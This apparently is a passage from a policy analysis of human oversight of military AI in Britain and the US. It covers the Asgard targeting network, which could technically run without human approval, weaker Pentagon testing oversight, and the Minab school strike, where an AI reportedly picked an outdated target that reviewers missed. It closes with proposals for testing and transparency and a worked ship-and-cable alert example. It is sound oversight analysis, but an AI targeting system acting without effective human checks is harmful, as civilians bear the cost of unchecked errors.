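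Asgard, the army's AI targeting network, is more worrying. The head of the army said it had cut a process that might have taken hours or days to seconds or minutes. A person currently approves strikes. Drone Wars UK cites a newspaper report that Asgard could technically run without human oversight, and that insiders did not rule this out if ethical and legal considerations changed. Human involvement therefore depends on policy, which ministers can change much faster than they could rebuild the system.

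It is also unclear whether Taskforce RAID's exemptions from "standard financial and procedural controls" extend to the AI safety rules, because "procedural" is a broad word. Knighton's examples were mostly about hiring and spending, and nothing in the launch announcement suggests that the exemptions remove the safety rules. The ministry could settle the matter by publishing a list of the controls that the taskforce may skip. The exemptions cannot cancel Britain's treaty duty to review new weapons. Even if every safety rule still applies, testers will have less time when a project has six months to deliver.

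The American checks also have problems. The congressional watchdog surveyed Pentagon AI projects, including target recognition, and found in October that they do not always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines, as Eisner (2026) reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The watchdog also examined the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, whose oversight list covered 237 to 266 programmes from 2021 to 2024, then shrank sharply in one year. Some programmes left for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests. But remaining staff told the watchdog that cuts had given them more programmes to oversee, often outside their expertise, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

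British officials should ask for the test results of any American software they are offered, because an American policy that requires testing does not prove that the software was tested enough.

### When a human approves but does not check

A US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, shows why having a person in the loop may not be enough. The strike allegedly relied on out-of-date information. Cole and Wilkinson write that an AI algorithm reportedly identified the target and human oversight failed to catch the error. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a potential war crime.

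Staff had to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets in days, work that had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts, according to a Bloomberg investigation cited in Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*. In a hypothetical case, ten teams sharing a thousand targets and working twelve hours a day for five days would have 36 minutes for each target, including the time to find recent photographs and work out what the building was now used for. At that pace, a reviewer could be present for every decision and still fail to notice that a target was a school.

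*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that supervision turns into rubber-stamping when people trust the machine too much and have too little time. This is plausible, but the Minab case does not prove that AI was to blame, because people with an old database and a deadline could have made the same mistake without it. AI makes the problem worse when it produces targets faster than a headquarters can add people to check them.

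### The guardrails that Cole and Wilkinson want

Cole and Wilkinson want the government to make testing mandatory, be open about how it uses military AI and help shape international rules. The ministry's usual position is that its existing processes already cover this. For example, in September 2025, a year before Cole and Wilkinson's article, Pollard said in an answer about the ministry's equipment branch that all use of certain commercial AI services was "assured through Secure by Design" and followed the ministry's AI policy (in Parallel Parliament's *Defence Equipment and Support* (2025)). Secure by Design is a method for building cyber security into a system from the start.

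The ministry's rules already require assurance, which narrows the disagreement. A stronger duty would change who can enforce that requirement. The ministry now writes the rules, decides whether a project has met them and keeps most of the evidence. Parliament could require an independent tester to approve high-risk systems, or make the ministry report every system that went into use without full testing.

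The ministry reasonably objects to a rigid law, because forces at war may need an imperfect program today more than a tested one in three months. But a law could let ministers waive a test as long as they recorded the reason and told a parliamentary committee, in private if necessary. Forces could then still get programs quickly, and someone outside the ministry could count the waivers.

The ministry could be open about its AI systems without helping an enemy. It could publish how many are in use, how many passed an independent test, and how often staff overruled them, while keeping secret the location of a sensor or the sound that triggers an alert.

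### An alert about a ship and a cable

Suppose a joint program detects a cargo ship two nautical miles from a cable, moving toward it at 10 knots with its anchor apparently on the seabed. The ship will reach the cable in 12 minutes. A duty officer needs about five minutes to compare the alert with radar and the ship's recent movements, which leaves about seven to radio the crew and for them to stop or turn the ship.

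Neither country's weapons policy applies to the alert, because the system doesn't attack anything. Britain's internal rules on dependable AI do apply, but they allow the software to act by itself, so the sensible amount of human involvement depends on what happens after the alert.

| Response | Harm if the alert is false | Cost of a five-minute check | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio warning | A nuisance for the crew | Over 40% of the time left | Software, while an officer watches |
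| Sending an unarmed drone to look | A drone in the wrong place | Modest | Software, within limits an officer has set |
| Sending a patrol ship from four hours away | Fuel, and a gap elsewhere | About 2% of the journey | The duty officer |
| Boarding the ship | A possible diplomatic dispute | Small beside the legal checks | Senior officers and ministers |

The crew could get an automatic radio message to check their anchor while the officer examined the evidence. At the false-alarm rate in the earlier example, about three innocent ships a day would get one. Most captains would put up with that, but some would start to ignore the messages, and a saboteur could learn which behaviour triggers them.

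The time a human check takes matters much less for every other response. Financial markets use pauses, known as speed bumps, to limit the damage from errors in automated trading. Keith Dear described them to a Lords committee in evidence published by UK Parliament, noting that trades can take 0.004 seconds. A pause can be dangerous when an incoming missile will arrive in ten seconds, but it adds little to the response time when the nearest ship needs four hours to arrive. The need for speed is therefore a poor reason to let software dispatch a warship, and it does not justify letting software fire on a merchant ship in peacetime.

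The ministry's existing process would make someone responsible for the program and require evidence that it was reliable. Cole and Wilkinson want guardrails that would make testing compulsory and give the public more information about the results. The program's test records should include storms, fishing fleets and ships with broken satellite navigation. The navy could then publish the yearly number of alerts and the share that were false.

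Testers should examine the officers as well. Airport security systems insert fake images of weapons into luggage scans to check that staff are paying attention. The navy could add false alerts to training shifts and record how many officers approved them without looking at the radar. If most did, requiring an officer's approval would provide very little human control.

A joint program also raises a problem that neither side's current rules seem to solve. If the alert came from a secret American sensor, British officers might see the warning without the recording behind it, so they could approve or reject it but not check it. The two offices could agree that every shared alert must include at least the type of sensor, the time of detection and the AI's confidence score. An officer who received none of these should get a second source before sending anyone to board the ship.
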